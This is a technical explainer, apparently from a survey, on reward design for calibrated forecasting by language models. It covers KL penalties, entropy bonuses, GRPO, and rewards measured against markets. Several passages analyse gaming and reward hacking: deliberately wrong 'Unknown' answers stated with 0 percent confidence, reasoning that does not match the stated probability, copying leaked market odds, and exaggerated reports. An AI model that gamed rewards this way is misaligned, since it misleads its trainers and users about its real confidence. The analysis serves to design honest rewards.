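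*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses asymmetric rules for models that state confidence in their own answers. One rule gives a reward of q if the answer is right and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Its weight is 1/(1 − q), so it behaves like half a Brier reward near zero and like the log reward near 1. Overstating confidence therefore loses more expected reward than understating it by the same amount, and the trained models tended to err in the direction that lost less. The paper also shows that adding a bonus for correct answers to the log reward can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

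For questions about events, an asymmetric scoring rule makes the reward depend on the wording. Under Beta(2,8), "Will the tariffs end by March?" with a 10 percent chance has a weight of 3.44. "Will the tariffs still be in force in March?" is the same question reversed, with a 90 percent chance and a weight of practically zero. The honest report is still the best answer to both, but a model learns almost nothing from the second wording.

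## How KL penalties and entropy bonuses shift forecasts

The score is often only one term in the training objective. Many programs subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model before training. Some add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choices. Either term can move the best forecast away from p, even under a strictly proper rule.

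KL is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own choices. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Let b now stand for the strength of the penalty (it no longer means a baseline). For a question with true probability p, the objective is

Σ_q π(q) S(q; p) − b Σ_q π(q) ln(π(q)/π_ref(q)),

and the policy that maximizes it is

π*(q) = π_ref(q) · exp(S(q; p)/b) / Z,

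where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the second formula for S(q; p) and substitute it into the first. The objective becomes b ln Z − b KL(π‖π*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses, and it is largest when π equals π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(reward/b) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. With b = 0, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which they call distribution collapse. This collapse is a defect in a model that should write varied text, but it is the goal for the forecast itself, since a policy that varies its report loses expected score.

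The smaller b is, the closer the optimal policy comes to always giving the same report. For an event with a 70 percent chance, reporting 70 percent earns 0.01 more Brier reward on average than reporting 60. The optimal policy's odds of reporting 70 rather than 60 are therefore the reference's odds multiplied by exp(0.01/b), which is 7.4 for b = 0.005 and about 22,000 for b = 0.001. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that weak penalties generally lead to such concentrated policies. They also point out that two responses with equal rewards keep the relative frequency they had in the reference, however small b is. Reports of 50 and 90 percent have equal expected Brier rewards when p is 0.7, so if the reference reports 50 more often than 90, the optimal policy does too.

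### The size of the pull

For the Brier reward, S(q; p) is −(q − p)² minus a constant, so the factor exp(S/b) is a bell curve centered on p with variance b/2. If the reference's reports also follow a bell curve, with mean m and variance s², the product is again a bell curve. Its mean is

(b · m + 2s² · p) / (b + 2s²).

Suppose the reference is centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the event has a 90 percent chance. With a KL coefficient of b = 0.005, the reference gets a weight of 0.005/0.025, or one fifth, so the reports average 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.045. With b = 0.001, the weight is about one twenty-first, and the reports average 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.022. The error in the average and the spread together reduce the expected Brier reward by 0.0084 in the first case and 0.0008 in the second.

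*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (Wang, 2026) derives the same formula for diffusion models and locates the crossover at b = 2s², where reward and reference have equal weight. For a given b, a reference with a narrower spread therefore has more weight. If the base model's reports had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.1, b = 0.005 would hold the average report at 0.56. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows this effect outside forecasting, in an experiment that fixed a reference policy's average behavior at 60 percent of the best performance and varied only its spread. Narrower references slowed or prevented learning.

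A KL penalty can also make forecasts too extreme. If the base model's forecasts are centered on 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true probability is 0.7, a penalty coefficient of 0.005 leaves the average forecast at 0.8. For a given spread and coefficient, a fixed fraction of the base model's error remains. When that fraction is one fifth and the base model is off by ten percentage points, the average forecast is off by two points, which lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.0004. For a decent forecaster, the loss at this coefficient is therefore slight unless its forecasts vary very little.

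The log reward gives a result that needs no approximation. Here exp(S/b) equals q^(p/b) (1 − q)^((1−p)/b). If the reference is a Beta(c, d) distribution, whose density is proportional to q^(c−1) (1 − q)^(d−1), the optimum is Beta(c + p/b, d + (1 − p)/b). This is how a Bayesian would update after 1/b outcomes of which a share p were yes. A Beta(12, 12) reference has the same mean and standard deviation as the bell curve in the example. Average reports under the two rewards are then:

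| True probability | Brier, b = 0.005 | Brier, b = 0.001 | Log, b = 0.005 | Log, b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.660 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.695 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.967 | 0.938 | 0.979 |

(The Brier columns don't account for the limits at 0 and 1, which would lower the last row by at most 0.003.) The pull shifts forecasts less under the log reward, because the expected log score falls faster as the report moves away from p. The same coefficient therefore affects forecasts differently under different scoring rules.

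A Bayesian's prior matters less as outcomes accumulate, but 1/b is a training setting that does not depend on how many outcomes the model has trained on. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty therefore pulls forecasts toward the reference as strongly after a million questions as after a hundred.

A KL penalty, which pulls forecasts toward the base model, can still be useful when data are scarce. Suppose the true probability of yes on some kind of question is 0.7, the base model's forecast is off by ten points, and training outcomes reveal only how often the answer was yes. With ten cases, forecasting the observed frequency gives an average squared error of 0.021 relative to the true probability, while giving the base model's forecast a weight of one fifth reduces the error to 0.014. Beyond about 190 cases, the same weight makes forecasts worse on average.

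### From reports to whole responses

In practice the penalty applies to the full text, of which the report is only the last few characters. The divergence splits into two parts:

KL(responses) = KL(reports) + Σ_q π(q) · KL(reasoning, given report q).

If the reward depends only on the report, changing the reasoning that leads to a given report does not raise the reward. The best policy therefore keeps the reference's reasoning for each report, which sets the second part of the divergence to zero and leaves the problem already solved. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence in the same way for tasks with right and wrong answers, and shows that a penalty on the full policy keeps the success rate below what the model could reach.

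The π_ref(q) in the formula is the total probability of all reference responses that end in q. A sound argument and a poor one that lead to the same number keep the same relative frequencies as in the reference. When the model searches for evidence, the formula holds for the final report given what the model has found, and the KL term also penalizes the model for searching differently from the reference.

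### Entropy bonuses

The entropy of π is the average of −ln π(q), and it is highest when all choices are equally likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that −KL(π‖π_ref) equals the entropy of π plus the average of ln π_ref. The last term is constant when π_ref is uniform, so an entropy bonus of strength a over reports is equivalent to a KL penalty of strength a toward the uniform distribution.

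Under the log reward, the optimum is proportional to q^(p/a) (1 − q)^((1−p)/a), a Beta(1 + p/a, 1 + (1 − p)/a) distribution. It peaks at p, but its mean is

(p + a) / (1 + 2a).

The mean report lies between p and 50 percent because there is more room for reports on that side of the peak. With p = 0.7 and a bonus of a = 0.1, the mean is 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent, which is also what a forecaster with a uniform prior would report after seeing seven yeses in ten cases. A bonus of 0.001 is more typical, and when p is 90 percent it lowers the mean only to 89.9 percent. Taking the most frequent report from many rollouts, rather than their average, would recover p.

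With an entropy bonus, the Brier reward produces reports that follow a normal distribution centered on p with variance a/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The cutoff matters only when p is near 0 or 1. With a = 0.001, an event with a 99 percent chance gets an average report of 97.8 percent, compared with 98.9 percent under the log reward. Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty can widen the spread of reports without changing their average. In the earlier Brier example with b = 0.005, adding a bonus of a = 0.001 keeps the mean at 0.82 and increases the standard deviation from 0.045 to 0.049.

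The analysis above assumes an entropy bonus on the distribution of reports. A bonus on every token instead makes the implicit reference uniform over all possible texts. At the optimum, each report then has a weight equal to the number of texts that end in it, multiplied by exp(S/a), and nearly all of those texts are nonsense. No sensible training run gets near this optimum, but the bonus pushes the model toward it. Because the reasoning takes up hundreds of tokens and the forecast only a few, the bonus acts mostly on the wording of the reasoning and affects the forecast indirectly.

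### References that move

In their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues reset the reference to the current policy at the start of each outer iteration of training. This limits how far the policy moves in one iteration but does not keep it near the original policy over many iterations. If each iteration reached its optimum, it would multiply the policy by exp(S/b), giving a total factor of exp(kS/b) after k iterations. A fixed reference with a penalty of b/k has the same optimum. In the Brier example with b = 0.005, the average report would be 0.82 after one iteration, 0.856 after two and 0.881 after five, and it would keep approaching 0.9.

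In practice, each iteration stops well short of its optimum, which weakens the penalty further. Just after a reset, the trained policy and the reference policy are identical, so the KL divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A training run that made only one update between resets would therefore proceed exactly as if there were no penalty.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that PPO's own objective similarly limits how far the policy moves at each step. It also reports that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. Early stopping also keeps forecasts near the base model's.

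### Normalized rewards and the penalty in GRPO

When rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation σ, a penalty coefficient of b acts like a coefficient of bσ on the undivided rewards. The penalty therefore weakens as the rollouts' reports converge. In the earlier group that reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.0005 after a yes and 0.0011 after a no. If the reports all lie within about one percentage point of 0.7, it acts like 0.00003 after a yes and 0.00007 after a no.

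At the usual strengths, a KL penalty would not stop the drift toward 0 and 1 that normalization causes. When reports on an event with probability p cluster with standard deviation s, the normalized advantage rises with the report at an average rate of (2p − 1)/s. If the penalty has coefficient b and the reference is a fixed bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, the drift would stop only after the average report had moved by roughly s(2p − 1)/b. With s = 0.1, p = 0.7 and b = 0.005, that distance is 8, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Stopping the drift at 0.7 from a start of 0.5 would require b to be about 0.2.

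Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, reach a compatible conclusion for questions with two possible answers and deterministic rewards. For large groups, they find that the better answer is guaranteed a minimum probability that depends only on the penalty's strength, not on how much better that answer is. They expect the reward to dominate at practical penalty strengths such as 0.04, then the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library.

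They also find that GRPO's penalty is not quite the one in the formulas above. The program estimates KL(π‖π_ref), but the gradient of its estimate follows the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference's choices. The optimum is then different. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it as

π*(q) = b · π_ref(q) / (λ − S(q; p)),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the Brier example with b = 0.005 and reports in whole percentages, this puts about 96 percent of the probability on a report of exactly 90 percent. The remainder stays spread out, mostly near the reference's forecasts, and the average is 0.89 instead of 0.82. The calculation treats each response as a single choice, whereas programs apply the penalty token by token, so it is only a guide. And the reference itself reports 90 percent about once in 75,000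 rollouts, so training would have to get there through intermediate reports.

### Published settings

The coefficients in work on probability forecasts are small or zero:

| Work | Reward | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Brier | 0.005 at the start | 0.001 | Reset each outer iteration |
| Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiment | Log | 0.001 | Not given | Not given |
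| Ye and colleagues, main system | Brier | 0 | 0 | None |
| Ye and colleagues, rebuilt version of Chandak and colleagues' method | Brier plus a bonus for correctness | 0.005 | 0 | Frozen base model |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Five proper rules | 0 | Not given | None |

In 2026 Turtel and colleagues said they dropped the KL penalty partly because it would bias the model by making it trade forecast quality against closeness to the reference model.

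No published experiment appears to have varied b or a and measured the effect on the calibration of event forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec used the same coefficient for every algorithm, so their results show only that calibration can be good with a penalty of 0.001 when the program does not normalize, and that the same penalty does not prevent severe overconfidence when it does. Ye and colleagues trained systems with and without a penalty, but those systems also differed in their rewards and training questions. The size of the pull in a real forecaster therefore has to be calculated, and the result depends on how widely the base model's reports vary.

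### Why keep a penalty

The main reason for a KL penalty is to keep the reasoning readable, which a score based only on the final number does not reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, for training without labels, that the KL penalty for collapsed reasoning grows at least in proportion to its length. For a rough comparison, in the Brier example with b = 0.005, moving the average report from 0.50 to 0.82 adds a penalty of 0.028. Producing 500 tokens of gibberish, each on average 2.7 times as likely under the new policy as under the reference, would add a penalty of 2.5, more than the whole range of the Brier reward. Even with b = 0.001, the penalty for the gibberish would be 0.5. A penalty too weak to shift the forecast much can therefore still keep the reasoning readable.

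This protection requires a fixed reference. If the reference follows the policy, the text can degrade a little in each iteration with hardly any KL penalty. This may be part of why Turtel and colleagues (2025) needed separate penalties for gibberish despite a KL coefficient of 0.005.

Preserving variety among reports is a weaker reason to use a KL penalty or entropy bonus. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself causes collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. Its remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which makes a policy choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Using this remedy on reports would spread them out permanently and lower the expected score. A forecaster needs variety mainly during training, when identical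 reports would give it nothing to learn from. Starting with a larger penalty or bonus and reducing it to zero would keep reports varied while the model learns, and neither would pull on the forecasts at the end of training.

Training could also exempt the stated probability from the KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* masks the answer in both the reward and the KL term, for a different purpose. A forecasting program could mask it only in the KL term, so that the best report for any given reasoning would again be p. But the model might then learn to write reasoning that supports 60 percent and then state 80 percent.

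## Rewards measured against a market, a crowd or rival forecasts

The rewards so far depend only on the forecast and the outcome. Many training questions come from prediction markets or forecasting sites, which also provide a second forecast of the same event, and a trainer may want to reward the model for improving on it. Here m is the probability that the market or crowd gives to a yes. The reward can include m in several ways, most of which change the best report. The table gives the best report for an event with a 70 percent chance when the market is at 60 percent and when it is at 80 percent.

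| Reward | Best report if m = 0.6 | Best report if m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier or log score minus the market's score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Squared error divided by the market's (negative) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 1 for a better score than the market's, otherwise 0 | Anything above 0.6 | Anything above 0.8 |
| Profit on one share, without fees | Anything above 0.6 | Anything below 0.8 |
| Logarithm of wealth after a Kelly bet | 0.70 | 0.70 |
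| Score against the market price in place of the outcome | 0.60 | 0.80 |

### Subtracting the market's score

The reward S(q, y) − S(m, y) averages S(q; p) − S(m; p). The second term does not contain q, so the best report is still p. This holds even if the market has more information than the model, because the model's report has no effect on the market's score.

Suppose the market is at 60 percent, the model believes 70 percent, and the model earns its Brier reward minus the market's. If its belief is right, reporting 70 percent earns −0.21 + 0.22 = +0.01 on average, and copying the market earns zero. The gap between the two reports is also 0.01 under the plain Brier reward, so subtracting the market's score gives the model no extra incentive to find what the market missed.

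Subtracting the market's score can reduce noise, much as subtracting a group average does. The Brier reward then differs between a yes and a no outcome by 2(q − m) instead of 2q − 1, so the noise falls if the report q is closer to the market's probability m than to 50 percent and grows if it is farther away. The subtraction also adjusts for the difficulty of questions, since an honest forecaster averages −0.25 on a coin flip and −0.0475 on an event with a 95 percent chance. PPO could benefit because its value model can't predict the outcome.

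Under mean-centering the market's score cancels exactly. Every rollout in a group faces the same price and the same outcome, so S(m, y) is one number c for the whole group, and

(r_i − c) − (group average − c) = r_i − group average.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the group's standard deviation either. GRPO therefore makes the same updates with or without the subtraction, whether or not it divides by the standard deviation, and so do RLOO and ReMax. The subtraction changes the updates only if rollouts in one group are compared with different market prices, or if the program subtracts the score from only some of the rewards.

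The reward for an unreadable answer may be such an exception. A reward of −1 is still safe, but a reward of zero, the same as for placing no bet, would encourage a model that is less accurate than the market to give no answer. The best model that Turtel and colleagues trained in 2025 had a Brier loss 0.039 higher than Polymarket's, so its average reward would have been −0.039, less than the zero it would get for not answering.

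### Peer scores, baseline scores and the gain over the crowd

Forecasting sites use differences of this kind to rank people. The baseline score on Metaculus compares a forecaster with someone who spreads probability evenly across the outcomes. On a yes-or-no question it is 100 · (1 + log₂ q_y), where q_y is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50 percent gets 0, certainty in the right answer would get 100, and a forecast of 0.1 percent for an event that happens gets −897.

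To compute a forecaster's peer score, Metaculus subtracts each other forecaster's log score from the forecaster's own, averages the differences and multiplies by 100. If the event happens, someone who said 70 percent gets 24.5 against two rivals who said 60 and 50 percent. Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is open.

The peer score is an instance of the competitive scoring rules that Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. Each contestant receives their own proper score minus the mean score of their rivals. The payments add up to zero, so the organizer needs no money. Honest forecasts still maximize a contestant's expected payment because nobody can influence a rival's score.

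The rule averages scores because averaging probabilities can reward the model for misreporting. Suppose a trainer compares the model with a crowd forecast, and the model's own report makes up a tenth of that forecast. If the true probability is 70 percent and the other forecasters say 60, the model maximizes its expected advantage in Brier score by reporting 69.1 percent. Moving its report toward the others makes the crowd's forecast worse, which raises the model's relative score. Including the model's own score in an average of scores, as GRPO's group average does, only shrinks the difference, so the best report is still 70 percent.

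Ye and colleagues measure the gain over the crowd as

Info-α = ln q_y − ln m_y,

where q_y and m_y are the probabilities that the model and the crowd gave to the actual outcome. Positive values favor the model. Before training, their model averaged −0.726, almost exactly what equal probabilities for all options would have earned (−0.727). After training, it averaged −0.399. In terms of the geometric mean, the model had given the actual outcome 48 percent as much probability as the crowd did, and training raised this to 67 percent.

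Info-α was used only for evaluation, and the model trained on the Brier reward. With mean-centering, Info-α would give the same updates as the plain log reward. No published event-forecasting run appears to have used a crowd-relative score as its reinforcement learning reward. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also used a plain Brier reward in *Do Your Own Research*, although their training questions came from Polymarket. They report that their model's lead over larger models was widest on questions on which the crowd was undecided.

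### Dividing by the market's score

Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of a forecaster's average squared error to that of a reference forecast. Applied to single forecasts as a reward, the ratio gives

1 − (q − y)² / (m − y)².

The divisor is (1 − m)² after a yes and m² after a no. This reweights the two outcomes, just as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does, and the best report satisfies

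odds(q) = odds(p) · odds(m)².

With a true probability of p = 0.7 and a market price of m = 0.6, the odds are 2.33 × 2.25 = 5.25, so the best report is 84 percent. If the market is exactly right at 70 percent, the best report is 93 percent. If the market price is 30 percent when the true probability is 70 percent, the best report is 30 percent, so the model learns to repeat a badly wrong price. The market's error is small when the outcome it priced as more likely occurs, and dividing by that small error magnifies the model's gain or loss. Dividing log scores has a similar effect, with a best report of 81 percent for p = 0.7 and m = 0.6.

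A skill score can reward dishonest reports when its ratio is computed separately for each forecast. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from dishonesty becomes negligible when the score is a ratio of averages over many independent forecasts.

A trainer who wants to give more weight to questions priced near 0 or 100 percent can divide by m(1 − m) instead. This is the market's expected squared error under its own price, and it does not depend on the outcome, so the reward stays strictly proper. A question priced at 95 percent then counts about five times as much as one priced at 60 percent. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it would cancel this weight too, apart from the effect of the small constant ε.

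### Paying for a win

Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 if its score beats the market's and 0 otherwise. If the market's probability is m, any report above m wins after a yes, and any report below m wins after a no. When the event's true probability p is 70 percent and m is 80 percent, a report above 80 percent wins with probability 0.7 and a report below it wins with probability 0.3. The reward therefore pushes the model above the market even though the true probability is below it. The model does best by reporting above m whenever p is above one half, but it should do so only when p is above m. Reports on the same side of m get the same reward however far they are from it, so 81 percent does as well as 100 percent.

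Lichtendahl and Winkler studied this incentive among human forecasters in 2007. They showed that a forecaster who wants to outscore a rival should typically report probabilities more extreme than their actual beliefs. Well-calibrated people may then look overconfident.

Deciding the winner over many questions still doesn't make honest reporting the best strategy, but it changes the direction of the distortion. For example, say that 100 independent events each have a 70 percent chance, the market gives each one 80 percent, and the prize goes to the better total Brier score. A forecaster who reports 70 percent on every event wins if more than 25 of them fail to happen, which has a probability of 84 percent. A forecaster who reports 79 percent wins if at least 21 fail to happen, which has a probability of 98 percent. The best strategy is now to move only slightly from the market's probability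 toward the true one.

Witkowski and colleagues designed honest competitions for a single prize in a paper of 2018. On each question, a lottery gives one of the n contestants a point. With scores between 0 and 1, contestant i wins it with probability

1/n + (1/n) · (score of i − average score of the others).

This lottery turns Kilgour and Gerchak's payment into a chance of winning. If three contestants report 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event with a 70 percent chance, and each is scored as 1 minus the squared error, their chances of winning average 32.7, 34.7 and 32.7 percent. The honest contestant has only a slight advantage on one question, but if a contest gives the prize to whoever collects the most points, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. The proof requires that learning about one event doesn't change a contestant's beliefs about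 another. A contest needs the lottery because it can't split the prize, but a training program can use the scores directly as rewards, so a lottery would only add noise.

### Profit and wealth

Profit seems a more natural reward for a model that forecasts better than a market. A yes share costs m dollars and pays 1 dollar if the event happens, and a no share costs 1 − m dollars and pays 1 dollar if it doesn't. In their 2025 evaluation, Turtel and colleagues simulated a trader who buys one yes share if the model's forecast is above the price and one no share if it is below, and pays an extra cent per share for fees and slippage. If the event has probability p, the average profit is p − m − 0.01 dollars on a yes share and m − p − 0.01 dollars on a no share. With p = 0.7 and m = 0.8, buying no earns 9 cents on average and buying yes loses 11.

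Unlike the reward for winning, profit takes the price into account, so it rewards a report for being on the right side of the price. But every report on that side earns the same profit. Profit is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and training on it would not favor a report of 70 percent over one of 20 percent when both are on the same side of the price.

This is why a forecaster can be less accurate than a market and still make money from it. If the true probability is 70 percent and the market price is 60, a forecast of 95 percent has a much larger expected Brier loss than the market's, yet it leads to a purchase with a positive expected profit. Over 1,265 questions, the simulated trader earned $52 using the best trained model's forecasts and $39 using those of OpenAI's o1, although both models had higher Brier losses than the market. These profits show that the models often chose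 the right side of the trade, but they are weak evidence about whether the models' probabilities were right.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduces the Prophet Arena benchmark and uses a similar measure, but spends 1 dollar on each market. The dollar buys more shares when the price is low, so bets on unlikely outcomes affect the score more. With p = 0.7 and m = 0.8, a dollar on no returns 1.50 dollars on average, and a dollar on yes returns 0.875 dollars. The return on no is either 5 dollars or nothing, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so it would be a very noisy training reward.

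To reward the level as well, the price must rise as the trader buys. Suppose a trader buys q − m yes shares while the price climbs steadily from m to q. The average price is (m + q)/2, and the profit is

(q − m) · (y − (m + q)/2) = ½ [(m − y)² − (q − y)²].

This is half the difference between the model's Brier reward and the market's. A trader who stops buying before the price reaches p leaves profitable shares unbought, and one who buys beyond p overpays for the last shares. Hanson's market scoring rules (2003) run whole markets on this principle by giving each trader their own proper score minus the previous trader's.

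Another way to fix the level is to reward the logarithm of wealth. Kelly showed in 1956 that a bettor maximizes long-run growth by dividing all wealth between the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. A bettor who follows the forecast puts a share q on yes and 1 − q on no. At market price m, one dollar becomes q/m after a yes and (1 − q)/(1 − m) after a no. The logarithm of this wealth is ln q − ln m after a yes and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − m) after a no, which is the model's log score minus the market's. Info-α can therefore be read as the log growth of a Kelly bettor's wealth at the crowd's prices. With p = 0.7 and m = 0.8, honest forecasts (q = p) give an average log gain of 0.028 per bet.

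The reward has to be the logarithm of wealth. Average wealth is p · q/m + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − m), a straight line in q, so reporting 0 or 1 would always maximize it. Log wealth also has the log score's unbounded penalty, since reporting zero for an event that happens bankrupts the bettor. Many gamblers limit their risk by betting only half their wealth. As a reward, this caps the penalty at ln 2, or 0.69, but it amounts to scoring the average of q and m. The best report is then 2p − m, which exaggerates the model's disagreement with the market. If the true probability is 70 percent and the market price is 60 percent, the best report is 80 percent.

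Language models trained on financial returns usually output trading decisions rather than probabilities. *Trading-R1* (2025) maps decisions to five signals from −2 to +2 and rewards them by the stock's return in excess of the market's, less a trading cost. A separate factor scales the penalty for calls in the wrong direction. If the penalty for a wrong call is twice the reward for an equally large correct one, buying has a positive expected reward only when the chance of a rise exceeds two thirds. The decision then shows whether the model's estimate is above or below a threshold.

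*FinSMART* (2026) rewards a judgment of whether news is positive or negative only if the stock's return, net of the market, exceeds a minimum. This return is sensitive to the day on which it is measured. In one dataset, it differed by about 5.0 percentage points between positive and negative articles on the day of publication, but by only 0.3 points when measured one trading day off.

### Using the price as the label

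Levy scored the report against the market price m alone. This removes the noise from outcomes, but the model then earns the highest reward by reporting m. The price is available as soon as the model answers, so training can use questions that are still open.

Price labels also remove the tilted target, because a report earns the same reward whether the event happens or not, so GRPO's divisor can't depend on the outcome. This may be part of why price labels worked better than outcomes in Levy's experiments.

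The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes rewarding a model against market prices instead of outcomes as reducing variance but adding bias, since prices can reflect thin trading, herding or participants' mistakes. The model learns the pricing errors that it can predict, because the report that maximizes the expected Brier or log reward is the average price given the information it sees. Suppose that information supports a probability of 70 percent, and the market prices half of such questions at 65 and half at 75, but the model can't predict which. The model learns to say 70, which is better than either price. If the market consistently prices such questions at 65, the model learns to say 65.

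Prices can also leak into the input. Levy gave the model summaries from a search system, and a summary that mentions betting odds would reveal the label, so the model could score well by copying it.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat the market, and they recommend using outcomes as well. They describe a 2024 method that combines the two by counting a forecast as correct if it lies between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. For example, if the price is 60 percent and the event happens, forecasts from 60 to 75 percent count as correct.

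This rule would not be proper as a reward of 1 or 0. If the accepted range includes its edges, repeating the price would always earn 1, because the price is at an edge whichever outcome occurs. If the range excludes its edges, a forecast slightly above the price earns p on average and one slightly below earns 1 − p, which is again the reward for winning.

### GRPO as a tournament among rollouts

Training with a group average already rewards a model for outscoring its own other forecasts. The RLOO advantage is a rollout's score minus the average score of the other rollouts in its group, which is how Kilgour and Gerchak pay competing forecasters. Both keep forecasts honest under a proper scoring rule because a forecast can't change the average subtracted from its own score. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so in a group of two the advantage depends only on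 which forecast scored higher, not on the size of the gap.

Gao and colleagues examine rewards that do depend on the other rollouts, such as bonuses for unusual answers. Let own(o) be the reward that response o can expect, and ext(o) the total reward that the other G − 1 responses can expect when o is in their group. Raising the group's average reward requires following own(o) + ext(o). They prove that unnormalized GRPO instead follows, up to a positive factor,

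own(o) − ext(o)/(G − 1).

The minus sign appears because the baseline includes the other responses' rewards, so a response that lowers those rewards also lowers the baseline and raises its own advantage. Gao and colleagues therefore describe GRPO as a zero-sum tournament. For an ordinary proper score, ext(o) is the same for every report and drops out.

Their experiment with survey answers resembles forecasting. The model gives one answer at a time, and the frequencies of its answers should match those of people in a given country. The reward is twice the share of respondents who chose the answer, minus the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer. On average, it is highest when the frequencies match. But in a group of two, a repeated answer lowers both rollouts' rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the group's average reward removes that penalty. Only popularity then matters,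 and the best policy is to give the most popular answer every time.

Training a 9-billion-parameter model confirmed the prediction. With groups of two responses, the model's squared error relative to the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49, and on 97 percent of the test items at least 90 percent of its samples agreed. With groups of four and eight, the error ended at 0.18, barely below the 0.20 before training. A corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. It reduced the error to about 0.08 at every group size.

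The result matters for forecasters if the trainer adds a term that involves the whole group. For example, the trainer might add a bonus for reports that differ from the others, to keep forecasts varied during training. This bonus would have no effect in groups of two, a third of its intended weight in groups of four, and three sevenths of it in groups of eight.

Gao and colleagues consider it harmless, on its own, to reward a response for the share of other rollouts it beats, but this is not true for forecasts of uncertain events. If an event has a 70 percent chance and three rollouts report 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they beat on average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of the others, so the most extreme report earns the highest average reward.

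A trainer might also want to reward the group's average forecast, because many systems average several rollouts before they answer. If every rollout receives the score of that average, all rewards in the group are equal and GRPO has no training signal. Team-GRPO would have one, but it would not train each report to be honest. With the Brier reward and reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where 0.7 is the honest report, it would give the outer two an average advantage of +0.03 each and the honest one zero, because removing either outer report would move the average away from 0.7. Two rollouts that forecast 50 and 90 percent score as well under this objective as two that forecast 70 percent, which is acceptable only if the deployed system also averages its forecasts.

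## Free-form answers with a stated confidence

Some forecasting questions ask who or what, such as Chandak and colleagues' question about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model names a person and states its confidence in that name. With a short fixed list of candidates, it could state a confidence in each, but here it has to choose one. Let p now be the chance that the chosen answer is right, q the stated confidence, and y the result, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because p depends on which answer the model chooses, though not on the confidence it states, the model has a new way to raise its score.

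When a model's stated confidence equals the probability p that its answer is right, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p). This is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right, and 0, the maximum, for an answer that is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The model can always give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", so the easiest way to get a perfect score is to do that with 0 percent confidence instead of trying to answer the question.

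Adding 1 for a right answer repairs this. The reward becomes 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, with an average of

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability as its confidence.

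The same bonus does not repair the log score. An honestly rated answer is then worth p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, at even odds. A surely wrong answer is still worth 0. The table gives the value of an honestly rated answer under four rewards:

| Chance of being right | Brier only | 1 if right + Brier | 1 if right + 2 × Brier | 1 if right + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
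| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, "Unknown" is the better response unless the model has an answer with at least a 65 percent chance of being correct. Doubling the Brier term puts the threshold at 50 percent.

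Damani and colleagues prove the general result. Let the reward be λ for a right answer plus a score S(q, y) for the confidence. Honest confidence is best for every answer if S is proper, and a likelier answer is never worth less than an unlikelier one exactly when

S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) ≤ λ for every p.

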